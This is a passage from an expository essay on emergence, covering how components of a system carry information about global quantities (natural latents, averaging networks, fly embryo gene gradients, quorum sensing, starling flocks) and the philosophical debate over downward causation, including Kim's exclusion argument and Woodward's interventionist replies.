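The conserved quantity can also be an average that no single step conserves exactly. Wentworth imagines cutting two pieces of string to match the length of a first piece, then two more to match each of those, and so on, with a random error of typical size $\sigma$ in every cut. After ten rounds there are 1,024 strings. Any one of them differs from the original by about $3.2\sigma$, because ten errors have accumulated. The average of all 1,024 is off by slightly less than $\sigma$, and it would stay below $\sigma$ after any number of further rounds. Someone who holds only one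 string therefore has a poorer record of the original length than the whole collection provides.

A reader commented below Wentworth's post that the mathematics is "pretty tautological", since it amounts to observing that a quantity cannot keep shrinking by a noticeable amount forever. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 critique by Erik, Leon and Lawrence, supplies a full proof. Its appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, points out that the theorem does not restrict how much information survives, so it holds equally well for a chain that preserves everything. The theorem also applies only in the limit of infinitely many steps, whereas the number of birds between a starling and the edge of its flock is finite.

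I think the critics are right about this, so the theorem alone doesn't show that distant parts of a system share only a few macro-variables. Whether they do depends on how much noise there is and what the system conserves. The appendix also quotes Wentworth's report that his and a colleague's attempt to calculate such summaries for the Game of Life "basically did not work".

### Summaries that different observers share

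Two components in different places might each receive some information about the whole and still summarise it in incompatible ways. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when this cannot happen. Their two observers, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different *latent* variables, meaning variables that they infer instead of observing directly. Alice's latent variable $\Lambda$ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

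- Mediation: once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$.
- Redundancy: either of $X_1$ and $X_2$ is enough by itself to determine $\Lambda$.

If Bob's latent variable also satisfies mediation, it captures everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common. That includes Alice's natural variable, because she can work it out from either one. So Bob's variable determines Alice's, whatever else it contains. Bob could also use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his variable, so Alice can guarantee that his variable determines hers only if $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine it, which is the redundancy condition. If both observers use natural latents, each can translate the other's exactly.

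Wentworth and Lorell's main example is temperature. In a gas at equilibrium, two well-separated chunks have the same temperature, and once it is known, the detailed state of one gives practically no information about the other. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, gives the size of the error: the temperature of $N$ particles is uncertain by a fraction of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

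A cubic micrometre of air contains about 25 million molecules, so its average energy per molecule matches the room's to about 0.02%. A single molecule's energy differs from the room's average by roughly 100%. A speck of gas therefore contains nearly perfect information about that average, while a single molecule contains very little.

Many systems, such as two coins that agree nine times in ten, have no exact natural latent. The only summary that can be worked out with certainty from either coin alone is a constant, which doesn't explain why the coins usually agree. Alice could use the first coin as her summary, but someone who saw only the second would have 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. The uncertainty can be smaller with larger samples. If a coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, someone who has seen a thousand flips has on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty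 about which side came up more often in another thousand. Wentworth and Lorell prove that their results still hold approximately when the conditions hold only approximately.

A looser definition doesn't require $X_1$ and $X_2$ to determine the summary. For example, a foggy mirror and goose pimples may both depend on a bathroom's temperature without determining it exactly. One would expect them to determine a coarser variable, such as whether the room is cold. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* offered a proof of this for the approximate case in August 2025. One step was invalid and its authors couldn't repair it, but they announced a new proof a year later.

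All of this guarantees only that a translation between the two summaries exists. A component may still lack the memory or time to compute its own summary.

### Details that stop mattering

A system's rules also contain a lot of detail, much of which has little effect on a large scale. *Invariance before structure* (2026) calls this *parameter-space compression*, as opposed to *state-space compression*, in which a coarse-grained variable such as temperature replaces the micro-state.

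In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) measured how well an observer could infer the parameters of two models from physics. In the first, particles hop along a line. Seven parameters give the chances that a particle stays where it is or jumps to one of the six nearest sites. They calculated the *Fisher information*, which measures how much a small change in the parameters changes the probabilities of different observations. After a single step, an observer can measure all seven parameters equally well. After several steps, the observer can measure three combinations of them best: the rate at which particles appear or vanish, their average drift, and how fast they spread.

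This happens because a particle's position after $t$ steps is the sum of $t$ independent hops. The lopsidedness of such a sum (its skewness) shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t}$, and the excess weight of its tails shrinks as $1/t$. After 100 steps, the skewness is a tenth of its value for one hop, and the excess tail weight is a hundredth. The individual hopping probabilities therefore affect the centre and width of the cloud of particles but have almost no effect on the rest of its shape.

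The second model was a magnet, represented as a 64 by 64 grid of spins that each point up or down. Its 13 parameters described an outside field and the couplings between nearby spins. Machta and colleagues set the model at the critical temperature, where regions of aligned spins occur at every size, and calculated what an observer could infer about the parameters from increasingly sparse selections of spins. The field and the distance from the critical temperature remained easy to infer, while the other eleven combinations of parameters became steadily harder.

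The team found the same kind of hierarchy in models of radioactive decay, a neural network and a cell signalling pathway. No general method exists for deriving a simpler model in these cases, and the hierarchy has been observed but not derived.

A component can ignore most of the micro-level rules if it only needs to predict the large-scale behaviour of its surroundings, but it cannot work those rules out from that behaviour. As Machta and colleagues put it, nobody can infer the bond angle of a water molecule from a measurement of diffusion.

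### Computing an average with two neighbours

Components can also compute a global quantity together, instead of finding it already present in their surroundings as in the cases so far. Suppose every node on a ring starts with a number and, in each round, replaces it with the average of its own number and those of its two neighbours. A third of each old number goes into each of three new ones, so the total never changes. Since the averaging also brings the numbers closer together, they all approach the average of the starting values.

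The speed depends on the size of the ring. One can write the differences from the average as a sum of waves around the ring, and the longest wave, with one crest and one trough, fades most slowly. In each round it shrinks by the factor

$$\lambda = \frac{1 + 2\cos(2\pi/n)}{3}.$$

For 10 nodes, $\lambda$ is 0.873, and the slowest error falls to 1% of its starting value in about 34 rounds. For 100 nodes, $\lambda$ is 0.9987, and it takes about 3,500 rounds. The number of rounds grows roughly as $0.35\,n^2$. In the larger ring, a signal from any node can reach every other node within 50 rounds, so the whole ring is inside each node's dependency cone long before the node's number is accurate.

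More or better-placed connections speed this up. In any network with symmetric averaging weights, the rate depends on how much the most persistent pattern of differences shrinks per round. Suppose each of 100 nodes averages its value with those of four others. If the four are the two nearest on each side of a ring, this pattern takes about 1,170 rounds to shrink to 1% of its original size. If they are chosen at random across the network, with every link mutual, it takes only about 40 rounds, and this number hardly rises for much larger networks. Random links work better because, however the network is divided into two halves, the number of links between them almost certainly grows in proportion to the number of nodes. A ring of any size can be cut into two halves joined by only six links.

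The nodes don't need names or a map of the network, but they do need to store fairly exact numbers, which the one-bit cells in the density classification problem cannot do. The average must also stay the same long enough for the nodes to get close to it. If the starting values keep changing every few hundred rounds, nodes on the ring of 100 are always approaching an average that is already out of date.

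### A nucleus in a fly embryo

The best measurements of what information about the whole reaches real components come from fruit fly embryos. A few hours after fertilisation, the embryo has a row of several dozen nuclei along its length. Each nucleus must switch on the right genes for its place in the body, but it has no direct way to measure its position.

One source of information is a protein called Bicoid, which is most concentrated at the head end of the embryo. Thomas Gregor and colleagues reported in 2007 that its concentration differs by about 10% between neighbouring nuclei. Its concentration at the same relative position also varied by about 10% between embryos, and one of the genes it controls responded to it with about 10% precision. Bicoid could therefore provide just enough information to distinguish a nucleus's position from its neighbour's.

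Bicoid and other signals control four *gap genes*, whose protein levels vary along the embryo. Dubuis, Tkačik and colleagues (2012), in *Positional information, in bits*, stained 24 embryos for all four proteins at once and measured the levels along the middle 80% of each. They picked embryos within a ten-minute window of development, because the levels change quickly. Then they calculated the mutual information between a nucleus's position and the level of each protein:

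| Gap gene | Information about position (bits) |
|---|---|
| *hunchback* | 2.26 |
| *krüppel* | 1.95 |
| *giant* | 1.84 |
| *knirps* | 1.75 |

A gene that was simply on in one region and off elsewhere could provide at most one bit, so the intermediate levels must also be reproducible enough to carry information. *Positional information, positional error, and read-out precision in morphogenesis* (2014) reports that the information from the four genes partly overlaps. The figures for the individual genes sum to 7.8 bits, whereas *Scale invariance in early embryonic development* (2023) gives about 4.2 bits for all four together, which is enough to fix a position to within about 1% of the embryo's length.

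Dubuis and colleagues describe this as nearly enough to give every nucleus a unique identity. They counted about 58 nuclei in the section they studied, which would take 5.9 bits to tell apart. The spacing between nuclei is about 1.4% of the embryo's length. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1% of that length, the best estimate from the four genes picks the right nucleus about half the time, and the right one or an immediate neighbour 96% of the time. "Nearly" is a little generous, but this is still remarkably good information for a single nucleus about its place in the whole.

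The 2023 paper used 301 embryos to test whether the gene levels carry information about position in micrometres or position as a fraction of the embryo's length, which differ because embryos vary in length. If the levels depend only on the fraction, knowing the embryo's length shouldn't help predict the levels at a given fraction. Knowing the length added close to zero bits of information. The gene levels at a given place therefore reflect its position relative to the whole embryo, such as "40% of the way along", but reveal almost nothing about the embryo's length. Similarly, anonymous nodes on a ring can find the proportion of ones but not the number of nodes.

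### Bacteria and the density of a crowd

Many bacteria release a small signalling molecule and switch on certain genes when its concentration is high, which biologists call *quorum sensing*. In the simplest model, each cell releases $p$ molecules per hour, and a fraction $\delta$ of the molecules breaks down or drifts away per hour. If there are $n$ cells per millilitre, the concentration settles at

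$$c = \frac{p\,n}{\delta}.$$

A cell that responds to $c$ thus responds to the density of the population, even though it touches at most a few other cells. Molecules from many cells mix in the liquid, and this mixing averages their contributions.

The same concentration of a signal molecule can result from many cells releasing it or from slow loss of the molecule. In 2009, James Boedicker and colleagues confined one to three cells of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in droplets of about 100 femtolitres, and some of the cells switched on genes that usually require a dense population. One cell in a droplet that small is equivalent to ten billion cells per millilitre, so the density was high even though there were few cells. The microbiologist Rosemary Redfield had argued in 2002 that cells may use the signal mainly to test how fast released molecules drift away. The droplet experiment fits that view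 at least as well as the usual one, that cells use the signal to sense population density. Under either view, a cell that only switches a set of genes on or off has at most one bit of information in that response.

### Starlings again

A starling seems to respond to six or seven neighbours, but its flight is correlated with that of birds much further away. In 2010, Andrea Cavagna and colleagues subtracted the flock's average velocity from each bird's and compared the remaining deviations. Two birds tended to deviate in the same direction if they were less than about a third of the flock's length apart. This was true of flocks with little more than a hundred birds and flocks with several thousand.

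Part of this result comes from the method. The deviations add up to zero, so birds that are far enough apart must deviate in opposite directions on average. But if each bird's influence faded over a fixed distance, the distance at which agreement ends would increase only slightly as flocks got larger. In the data, it increased in proportion to the flock's length.

Long-range correlations can arise without birds seeing the whole flock. In 2012, William Bialek and colleagues fitted a model to how closely neighbouring birds align. The model included interactions only between near neighbours, yet it correctly predicted the correlations across the flock. Similarly, in the ring of averaging nodes, purely local updates make distant numbers agree.

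### Carrying, using and representing

A bird's velocity carries information about the flock, but this doesn't establish that the bird uses it as information about the flock. The same distinction applies to every component in this section. A gas molecule's speed carries a little information about the gas's temperature, but at a given speed, the molecule would collide in exactly the same way in a hotter or colder gas.

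To test whether a component uses information about the whole, one can change the local signal while holding the global quantity fixed, and see whether the component behaves as if the global quantity had changed. The droplet experiment comes close to this, since the signal rose without an increase in the number of cells, and the cells responded. In the fly, Dubuis and colleagues found that the later stripes of gene activity form at positions that are reproducible to within 1%, which suggests that the nuclei use the precision available. Better evidence came in 2019, when Mariela Petkova and colleagues worked out from normal embryos which position each combination of gap gene levels indicates. When they applied the same mapping to mutant embryos with distorted levels, it predicted where the mutants' stripes would appear, including stripes in the wrong places.

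A component *represents* a global quantity only if it has an internal state whose role is to stand for that quantity, and which can therefore be wrong. Using a signal correlated with the quantity is not enough. A nucleus in a mutant embryo arguably has such a state, because it forms the stripe that belongs somewhere else. Nobody has done a comparable experiment with starlings, which would require changing what one bird sees of its neighbours without changing how the flock flies.

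Peterlein's claim that no component has access to the global state is therefore false for many macro-variables. A speck of air, a nucleus and a node on a ring each contain good information about a macro-variable, and the nucleus uses that information. The claim is nearly true of the micro-state, which has far more possible values than any small component can distinguish, and of recent changes whose effects have not yet reached the component.

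A component can learn a macro-variable, or global quantity, only if its surroundings contain information about it. Almost every part of a system contains some information about averages, but not about whether a total is even or odd. In a row of 100 fair coins, someone who sees 99 of them has no information about whether the total number of heads is even.

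## Whether a whole can cause changes in its parts

A bacterium that switches on certain genes when its population is dense seems to respond to a property of the whole population, so it is natural to say that the density caused the change. Many philosophers doubt that this can be literally true, because a whole consists of its parts and seems to have no causal power beyond theirs.

*Downward causation in hierarchically organized biological systems* (Campbell, 1974) gave this kind of influence its name. Campbell, a psychologist, used a termite's jaw as his example. In a retelling by Counterbalance, an educational website, an engineer working with the same materials could hardly improve on the jaw. The termite's genes specify the proteins that make up the jaw, but this doesn't explain why the termite has those genes rather than others. Campbell's answer was natural selection. Termites whose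 jaws were poor levers fed less well and left fewer offspring, so how well the whole jaw worked helped determine which DNA termites carry today.

A gene affects a termite's jaw, the jaw affects how many offspring survive, and the survivors carry the gene into the next generation. Each step is ordinary causation from earlier to later, and the jaw never alters that termite's own DNA. Campbell noted that the influence runs downward, from jaw to DNA, only if one treats several generations as a single instant.

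### Selection, constraint and difference-making

People have since used "downward causation" for at least three relations. One is Campbell's *selection*, in which a property of the whole affects which components survive or multiply, and so changes the make-up of a population over time.

Selection can also give a component an internal estimate of a global quantity. *Causal non-locality can arise from constrained replication* (van Hateren, 2015) models systems that copy themselves in a changing environment. A type of system does best if its members change their state a lot when the type's growth rate is low and only a little when it is high. Members can't measure that rate directly, but they can carry an internal estimate of it, and selection favours types with better estimates. The growth rate then influences each member's behaviour only through the estimate, which is a local variable.

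Other writers use "downward causation" to mean a *constraint*, something that limits what components do. Principia Cybernetica's *Downward Causation* gives the example of a standard of measurement. People with slightly more authority use one unit slightly more often than its rivals, and once that unit becomes the standard, everyone is expected to use it. Similarly, the walls of a cylinder constrain a gas, and slow variables can limit fast ones. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson used the phrase "reconstitutive downward causation" for the way institutions reshape people's habits, but he concedes in *Downward Causation* (2011) that the word "causation" in this phrase is misleading.

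The remaining sense is *difference-making*, in which changing a macro-variable now changes the micro-state later. This sense concerns one particular system and matters most for asymmetric causality. The cosmologist George Ellis's test for it is to manipulate the higher-level variable and see whether lower-level variables reliably change.

Ellis distinguishes five types of top-down causation, which do not correspond one-to-one with these senses. In the simplest, a higher-level structure determines what the parts do, as a computer's program determines which transistors switch. The others are feedback control with fixed goals, selection, feedback control with goals that adapt, and the deliberate choice of goals by thinking beings.

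The physiologist Denis Noble's best-known example of a whole affecting its parts is the heartbeat. Currents through pores called ion channels change the voltage across the membrane of a pacemaker cell, and the voltage in turn opens and closes the channels. When Noble held the voltage constant in a computer model, the currents stopped oscillating, even though he had not changed the channels.

### What composition already explains

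Some apparent cases of downward causation are not causal. *Top-down causation without top-down causes* (Craver and Bechtel, 2007) gives the example of a man pushing a cart of hot dogs. He causes the cart and the hot dogs to move. But the movement of the loaded cart does not cause the hot dogs to move, because their movement is part of it.

The loaded cart and the hot dogs are related by *composition*, meaning that the parts make up the whole at the same moment. Likewise, a starling flock's average velocity is the average of its birds' velocities, so it cannot change unless at least one bird's velocity changes. No signal has to pass between the flock and the bird.

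Craver and Bechtel give several reasons for not calling the relation between a whole and its parts causal. Causes and effects are normally separate events, so nobody thinks that speaking a whole sentence causes you to speak its first half. Causes also normally come before their effects. If a property of the whole and a property of a part caused each other at the same instant, each would have to exist before the other could. And most causes are not interchangeable with their effects. A virus causes spots, but painting spots on someone's skin won't give them the virus. With wholes and parts, a change in either brings a change in the other.

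Harder cases combine composition with ordinary causation. When a man named Hal starts a tennis match, his muscle cells begin to take up more glucose. Craver and Bechtel trace this change to causes within the activity of playing tennis. Nerve signals make his muscles contract, and the contraction converts a molecule called ATP into ADP. The extra ADP speeds up the reactions that break down glucose. Because the nerve signals and contractions are part of playing tennis, some parts of the activity cause changes in other parts, and the activity as a whole does not act on anything inside it. Craver and Bechtel call this combination a *mechanistically mediated effect*. They think it covers every intelligible case of causation between levels of a mechanism, both upward and downward.

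Norton (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Causation*, attacks the general principles behind their argument. In Newton's physics, gravity acts instantly, so a cause and its effect can be simultaneous. Laplace regarded the present state of the universe as the cause of its future state, which would make the state of the entire solar system today a cause of tomorrow's eclipse. Norton is right that these principles are not established, but the flock's velocity is an average of the birds' velocities whether or not some causes act instantly.

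Norton's own example of downward causation shows how easy it is to mix the two relations. Warming water increases the probability that a molecule moves upward fast enough to escape from the surface. If escape requires an upward speed of at least $v_0$, this probability is roughly proportional to

$$e^{-m v_0^2/2kT},$$

where $m$ is the mass of the molecule, $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. The formula gives about the same dependence on temperature as the standard equation for vapour pressure, which doesn't mention molecules. Norton treats the temperature as a higher-level cause of the probability. However, at equilibrium the temperature just summarises how the molecules' speeds are distributed, and that distribution includes the proportion of fast ones. This part of the relation looks like composition. The escape of a molecule a moment later is a better candidate for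 an effect.

Because a whole is composed of its parts, it cannot cause changes in them at the same moment, but it might still affect a part at a later time.

### Kim's exclusion argument

The best-known argument against the idea that a whole can cause changes in its parts comes from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. Writing about the mind, he asked how a desire could move an arm if it is something other than a state of the brain. The same reasoning seems to apply to any higher-level property.

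Suppose a woman wants tea at noon and reaches for the kettle a second later. Let $M$ be her desire, $P$ the state of her brain at noon, and $P^*$ the contraction of a muscle in her arm. Kim's argument uses four premises:

- *Supervenience:* higher-level properties cannot differ unless lower-level properties differ. Two people in exactly the same physical state would have the same desires, although many different brain states could amount to wanting tea.
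- *Closure:* every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
- *No systematic overdetermination:* effects do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes, as a death does when two bullets hit the heart at once.
- *Distinctness:* the higher-level property is not identical to the lower-level one.

Suppose $M$ causes $P^*$. By closure, the muscle contraction also has a sufficient physical cause, $P$. By distinctness, $M$ and $P$ are different causes, so the contraction would have two sufficient causes, as would every other action that follows from a desire. This is the systematic overdetermination that the third premise rules out. Closure requires us to keep $P$, so $M$ is not a cause of the contraction.

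Supervenience rules out the reply that the desire acts by a route of its own. The desire comes with the brain state, and only one physical process leads from that state to the muscle. Baumgartner's *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism* quotes Kim's remark that $M$, here the desire, would have to "ride piggyback on physical causal chains". Kim finds it a mystery what would entitle $M$ to do so.

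Because of supervenience, the argument also applies to causation within the higher level. If the woman's desire for tea leads to a desire for a biscuit, it can only do so by causing the brain state that amounts to wanting a biscuit. That would be downward causation, which the argument has just excluded. In 2003, the philosopher Ned Block objected that the same reasoning would deprive cells, molecules and atoms of causal power in turn, so that nothing would cause anything if there is no lowest level.

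### Testing the premises

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* sorts the main positions by what they reject. Dualists who think mind and body interact reject closure, the principle that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. Reductionists deny that the mental is distinct from the physical, and compatibilists reject the principle that one sufficient cause excludes another. Epiphenomenalists keep all these principles and accept that the mind has no effects.

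Supervenience is the safest premise for macro-variables, because by definition they cannot differ between two identical micro-states. The only difficulty is deciding which components to include in the micro-state. Woodward's *Downward Causation and Levels* gives the example of a monkey whose rank in its troop affects the genes that control its serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. Two monkeys in identical physical states can have different ranks, because rank also depends on the other monkeys. Rank therefore supervenes on the troop rather than on the individual, and its influence on a monkey's serotonin is partly the influence of the other monkeys.

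Closure is true by construction in a cellular automaton, where each micro-state fixes the next. In nature, quantum theory gives only a probability that a radioactive atom will decay in the next hour, so the decay has no *sufficient* cause of any kind. Norton notes that Kim's footnote cites a paper in which E. J. Lowe makes this objection. Lowe also rejected a version of closure that replaces sufficient causes with probabilities. But chance at the micro-level does not give a macro-variable any influence, because the macro-variable would have to change the probabilities beyond what the micro-state already does.

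People sometimes defend closure by saying that a non-physical cause would have to add energy to the physical world, which conservation laws forbid. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* replies that a cause can work by preventing something that would have prevented the effect. Someone who distracts a goalkeeper helps a goal to happen without adding any energy to the ball. The conservation laws therefore don't prove closure. It is logically possible for something non-physical to act in this way, but the argument provides no evidence that anything does.

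The premise about overdetermination is weaker than it looks. Two bullets hitting a heart at once is a coincidence, since either could have hit without the other. The woman's desire and her brain state are not independent, so it is no coincidence that both are present whenever she reaches for the kettle. Norton adds that in a 1989 paper, Kim exempted cases in which the two supposed causes are really one, or one is reducible to the other. Heating water and energising its molecules are the same event under two descriptions, so if one causes evaporation, so does the other. On Norton's reading, Kim's principles support most of the usual examples of downward causation.

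This reply rejects distinctness, as does *The Identity Theory as a Solution to the Exclusion Problem* (Robb, 2013), which argues that every mental property is a physical property. Rejecting distinctness preserves the higher-level cause, but only by making it nothing more than the lower-level one.

For flocks, distinctness depends on whether we compare properties or particular events. A flock's velocity is a different property from its micro-state, because many micro-states give the same velocity. But on a particular occasion, the flock's moving north at ten metres per second seems to be nothing more than its birds moving as they do. Kim's argument is much stronger if causes are properties than if they are particular events.

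### The voltage across a nerve membrane

Woodward defends downward causation with an account of causation based on interventions. On this account, $X$ causes $Y$ if some possible intervention on $X$ would regularly change $Y$ or its probabilities. The causation is downward if $X$ is at a higher level than $Y$.

His main example is the model of the nerve impulse that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, after experiments on a giant nerve fibre of the squid. The membrane of the fibre contains channels that let sodium or potassium ions through. If $V$ is the voltage across the membrane, then

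$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = -\big(I_{\text{Na}} + I_{\text{K}} + I_{\text{leak}}\big),$$

where $C$ is the membrane's capacity to store charge and the terms in brackets are the sodium, potassium and leakage currents. The currents therefore change the voltage, which is upward influence. The voltage also affects how easily the sodium and potassium channels conduct, which looks like downward influence, because the channels are parts of the membrane. A small rise in voltage opens sodium channels, the sodium that flows in raises the voltage further, and then the sodium channels close and potassium flows out. The result is a brief electrical pulse.

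Hodgkin and Huxley separated the two directions of influence with a *voltage clamp*, a circuit that supplies whatever current is needed to keep the voltage at a chosen value. With the clamp on, the channels no longer affect the voltage, so if they respond to a new setting, the voltage must have caused the response. The channels responded as the model predicts. With the clamp off, experimenters can also alter the channels with chemicals and watch the voltage change. Woodward concludes that the voltage and the channels influence each other. He sees no problem with this causal cycle, because each direction can be tested separately by experiment and each influence takes a little time.

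Woodward also agrees with Craver and Bechtel that wholes do not act on their parts. Causal relations hold between variables, and a membrane is a thing, not a variable. Although the channels are parts of the membrane, a channel's conductance is not part of a voltage. Woodward counts two variables as separate enough to be cause and effect if each could in principle take any of its values whatever the value of the other, a test he calls *independent fixability*. Saying "hello" and saying it loudly fail this test, since nobody can do the second without the first. Voltage and conductance pass, and the clamp lets experimenters set them separately in practice.

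Woodward adds the further condition that an intervention on a macro-variable must have the same effect, or nearly the same, however the components realise the new value. The philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines used total cholesterol, the sum of two kinds, to illustrate how this condition can fail. If one kind raises the risk of heart disease and the other lowers it, raising total cholesterol has no definite effect on the risk.

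A macro-variable can meet this condition for one effect and fail it for another. Cellular automaton rule 146 again provides an example. Suppose its cells are grouped into blocks of three, and three neighbouring blocks consist entirely of ones. The left block can be changed in seven ways, and each leaves the middle block with at least one zero three steps later. But if the left block becomes 011, the central cell of the middle block is still 1 after three steps, and if it becomes 110, that cell is 0. "Breaking up the left block" therefore has a definite effect on whether the middle block stays all ones, but its effect on the central cell depends on how the left block is broken up.

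This suggests that downward causation requires more than causation between macro-variables. The future state of a particular component must depend on the macro-variable but not on which underlying details produce it. Ion channels appear to meet this condition. Many arrangements of ions produce the same voltage, and in the Hodgkin-Huxley model, the differences between them don't affect how the channels open and close.

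The example is also more local than the phrase "the whole membrane" suggests. Hodgkin and Huxley ran a wire along the inside of the fibre to keep the voltage the same throughout. In an ordinary neuron, the voltage varies from place to place, and each channel responds to the voltage across the membrane around it. That local voltage is still a macro-variable compared with the positions of individual ions.

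### Changing the whole while holding the parts fixed

Baumgartner argues that Woodward's theory, as set out in a 2003 book, rules out the downward causation that many philosophers hoped it would support. Testing whether $M$ causes $P^*$ under this theory requires changing $M$ while holding fixed every other variable not on a causal path from $M$ to $P^*$. The intervention must also not affect $P^*$ by a route that bypasses $M$.

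If $M$ supervenes on $P$, neither requirement can be met. The experimenter would have to hold $P$ fixed while changing $M$, because $P$ is a cause of $P^*$ and not an effect of $M$. But $M$ cannot change unless $P$ does. Any intervention on $M$ therefore also changes $P$, which gives it a second route to $P^*$. For example, nobody can turn a flock's average velocity to the left without changing any bird's velocity. Baumgartner's argument assumes only that physical effects have physical causes. Those causes need not be sufficient, so the argument still holds if quantum events happen by chance.

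Woodward (2021), in *Downward Causation Defended*, replies that this objection misunderstands interventions on variables that depend on one another without one causing the other. Researchers hold other variables fixed to remove misleading correlations. For example, a falling barometer reading precedes a storm, but changing the reading while holding the air pressure fixed shows that the reading does not cause the storm. This test works because the reading can change without the pressure changing. But a macro-variable cannot change while the micro-state that determines it stays fixed, so this test cannot be applied to it.

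Woodward proposes a different test for such variables, in which one sets the macro-variable to some value and then varies the micro-state without changing that value. If the effect stays the same, the macro-variable captures everything about the micro-state that matters for that effect.

*Higher-Level, Downward and Specific Causation* reports Baumgartner's later objection, from 2013, that the modified theory allows for downward causation but makes it impossible in principle to find evidence for it. Every experiment that changes $M$ also changes $P$, so the results fit the hypothesis that both are causes just as well as the hypothesis that only $P$ is. The paper argues in response that finer notions, such as whether a cause is specific or proportional to its effect, can justify claims of downward causation.

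Baumgartner seems to be right about what the experiments cannot show. The voltage clamp stops the voltage from depending on the channels, but the voltage still depends on the ions whose charges produce it. The clamp therefore resolves the worry about wholes and parts but not Kim's. Experiments can show whether the details of the ions' arrangement matter once the voltage is given, a fact about the membrane that an engineer or a doctor could use.

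*Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation* (2024) challenges Woodward's defence with two necessary conditions that he has defended more recently. One difficulty for his approach is that some philosophers define mental states by what they do. They might define pain as whatever state makes people wince. If pain always produced wincing by definition, nobody could set pain to "present" and wincing to "absent". The two would then fail independent fixability, so on his approach pain could not cause wincing. This matters less for a voltage or an average velocity, which can be defined without mentioning its effects.

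### The pigeon that pecks at red

In a 2009 paper, Christian List and Peter Menzies went further and argued that a higher-level cause can exclude a lower-level one. They used an example Stephen Yablo introduced in 1992. A pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red, and at nothing else, pecks at a scarlet chip. Did it peck because the chip was red or because the chip was scarlet?

List and Menzies define a cause as a *difference-maker*. $X$ makes a difference to $Y$ if $Y$ would occur in the most similar situations where $X$ occurs, and would not occur in the most similar situations where $X$ doesn't. Redness meets both conditions, because the pigeon would peck at any red chip and would not have pecked if this chip had not been red. Scarlet fails the second condition, because if the chip had not been scarlet, it might well have been crimson, and the pigeon would still have pecked.

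A macro-variable relates to one of the micro-states that realise it roughly as redness relates to scarlet. If the ions near a nerve membrane had been in slightly different positions, the voltage and the behaviour of the channels would have been almost the same. By this test, the voltage made the difference, rather than the exact arrangement of ions. Measures such as effective information are meant to quantify such comparisons.

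Whether redness or scarlet makes the difference depends on how the pigeon was trained and which chips are available. If the pigeon had been trained to peck only at scarlet, scarlet would be the difference-maker, since some red chips would not make it peck. If the experimenter has only scarlet and blue chips, a chip that wasn't scarlet would have been blue, so both redness and scarlet count as difference-makers. List and Menzies accept this and conclude that Kim's exclusion principle is true in some cases and false in others.

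Kim could reply that List and Menzies have changed the subject. The light that reached the pigeon's eye was scarlet light, not redness in general, and it set off a process in the retina that ended in a peck. Kim would be treating a cause as whatever *produces* the effect, whereas List and Menzies ask what the effect *depends* on, and in this case the two questions have different answers.

### Weak emergence and delegated causality

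Mark Bedau took a more modest position in 1997. He called a macro-state *weakly emergent* if it follows from the micro-level rules and outside conditions, but can only be derived through step-by-step simulation. On his view, the causal powers of such a macro-state are those of its parts in their particular arrangement. The macro-state adds no force of its own, so Kim's objection that the levels would compete as causes does not apply. The higher level remains useful for explanation because no shorter derivation can replace the simulation.

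However, being hard to derive and making a difference are separate properties. A glider in the Game of Life is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Its path across an empty grid is easy to predict, so the glider is hardly emergent by Bedau's definition. But it is a good candidate for a higher-level cause, since a cell 20 places ahead on its path will come alive within about 80 steps if the glider is there and stay dead if it isn't. A region of random-looking activity may be predictable only by full simulation and still have no macro-variable that reliably makes a difference to a particular cell. Weak emergence therefore explains why people need higher-level descriptions but not which of them describe causes.

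Vidunas (2017), in *Delegated Causality of Complex Systems*, treats a system's readiness to respond as part of the cause. He calls a system *primed* if moderate changes in its boundary conditions can produce complex and potentially useful behaviour. *Delegated causation* is the relation between a primed system and the outside or emergent influence that drives it. His prototype is a row of dominoes, where the initial push is an ordinary intervention and the row's readiness to fall is the delegated side of the same event. His other examples include a fertilised egg driven by its genome and a prey population driven by its predators.

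Delegated causality is a reminder that a small push has large effects only where something is ready to amplify it. Vidunas claims it also shows how micro-level dynamics can give rise to macro-level causes, and that it casts doubt on Kim's closure premise because a primed system gets part of its direction from outside. But the outside influence is physical too. If one counts the finger together with the dominoes, every fall still has a physical cause, so closure survives. Vidunas compares delegated causality to Gödel's incompleteness theorem without deriving either from the other, and describes his argument as "not deep formally". Delegated causality is best taken as a vocabulary for describing sensitive systems, and it doesn't answer the exclusion argument.

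### One ion channel

The two sides agree about almost everything that happens when a sodium channel opens. The positions of the ions determine the voltage at each moment. A change in the electric field around the channel moves its charged parts and makes it more likely to open. If an experimenter changes the voltage with a clamp, the channels respond predictably. Different arrangements of ions with the same voltage have almost the same effect. Both sides also accept that the only forces acting on the channel are those that physics already describes.

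Woodward would say that the voltage caused the channel to open, because changing the voltage changes how likely the channel is to open. List and Menzies could add that the exact arrangement of ions was not the cause. Craver and Bechtel's account suggests that the change in voltage consisted of changes in the ions, and that these changes caused the channel to open at the level of the ions. For Kim, the voltage could be a cause only if it were identical to some state of the ions. Given the same facts, they would all predict the same result for every experiment on the channel.

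The remaining dispute is about whether "cause" should mean what produces an effect or what the effect depends on. Norton thinks that calling a process causal is just labelling, as when a florist calls some plants flowers and others weeds. The label can still be useful. Someone who wants to control a nerve cell needs to know that setting the voltage is enough, while someone who wants to know how the channel opens needs to know about the charges. The dispute would be factual if Woodward or his critics claimed that ions in a living membrane move differently from what the laws for ions predict, but none of them do.

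## How upward and downward influence differ

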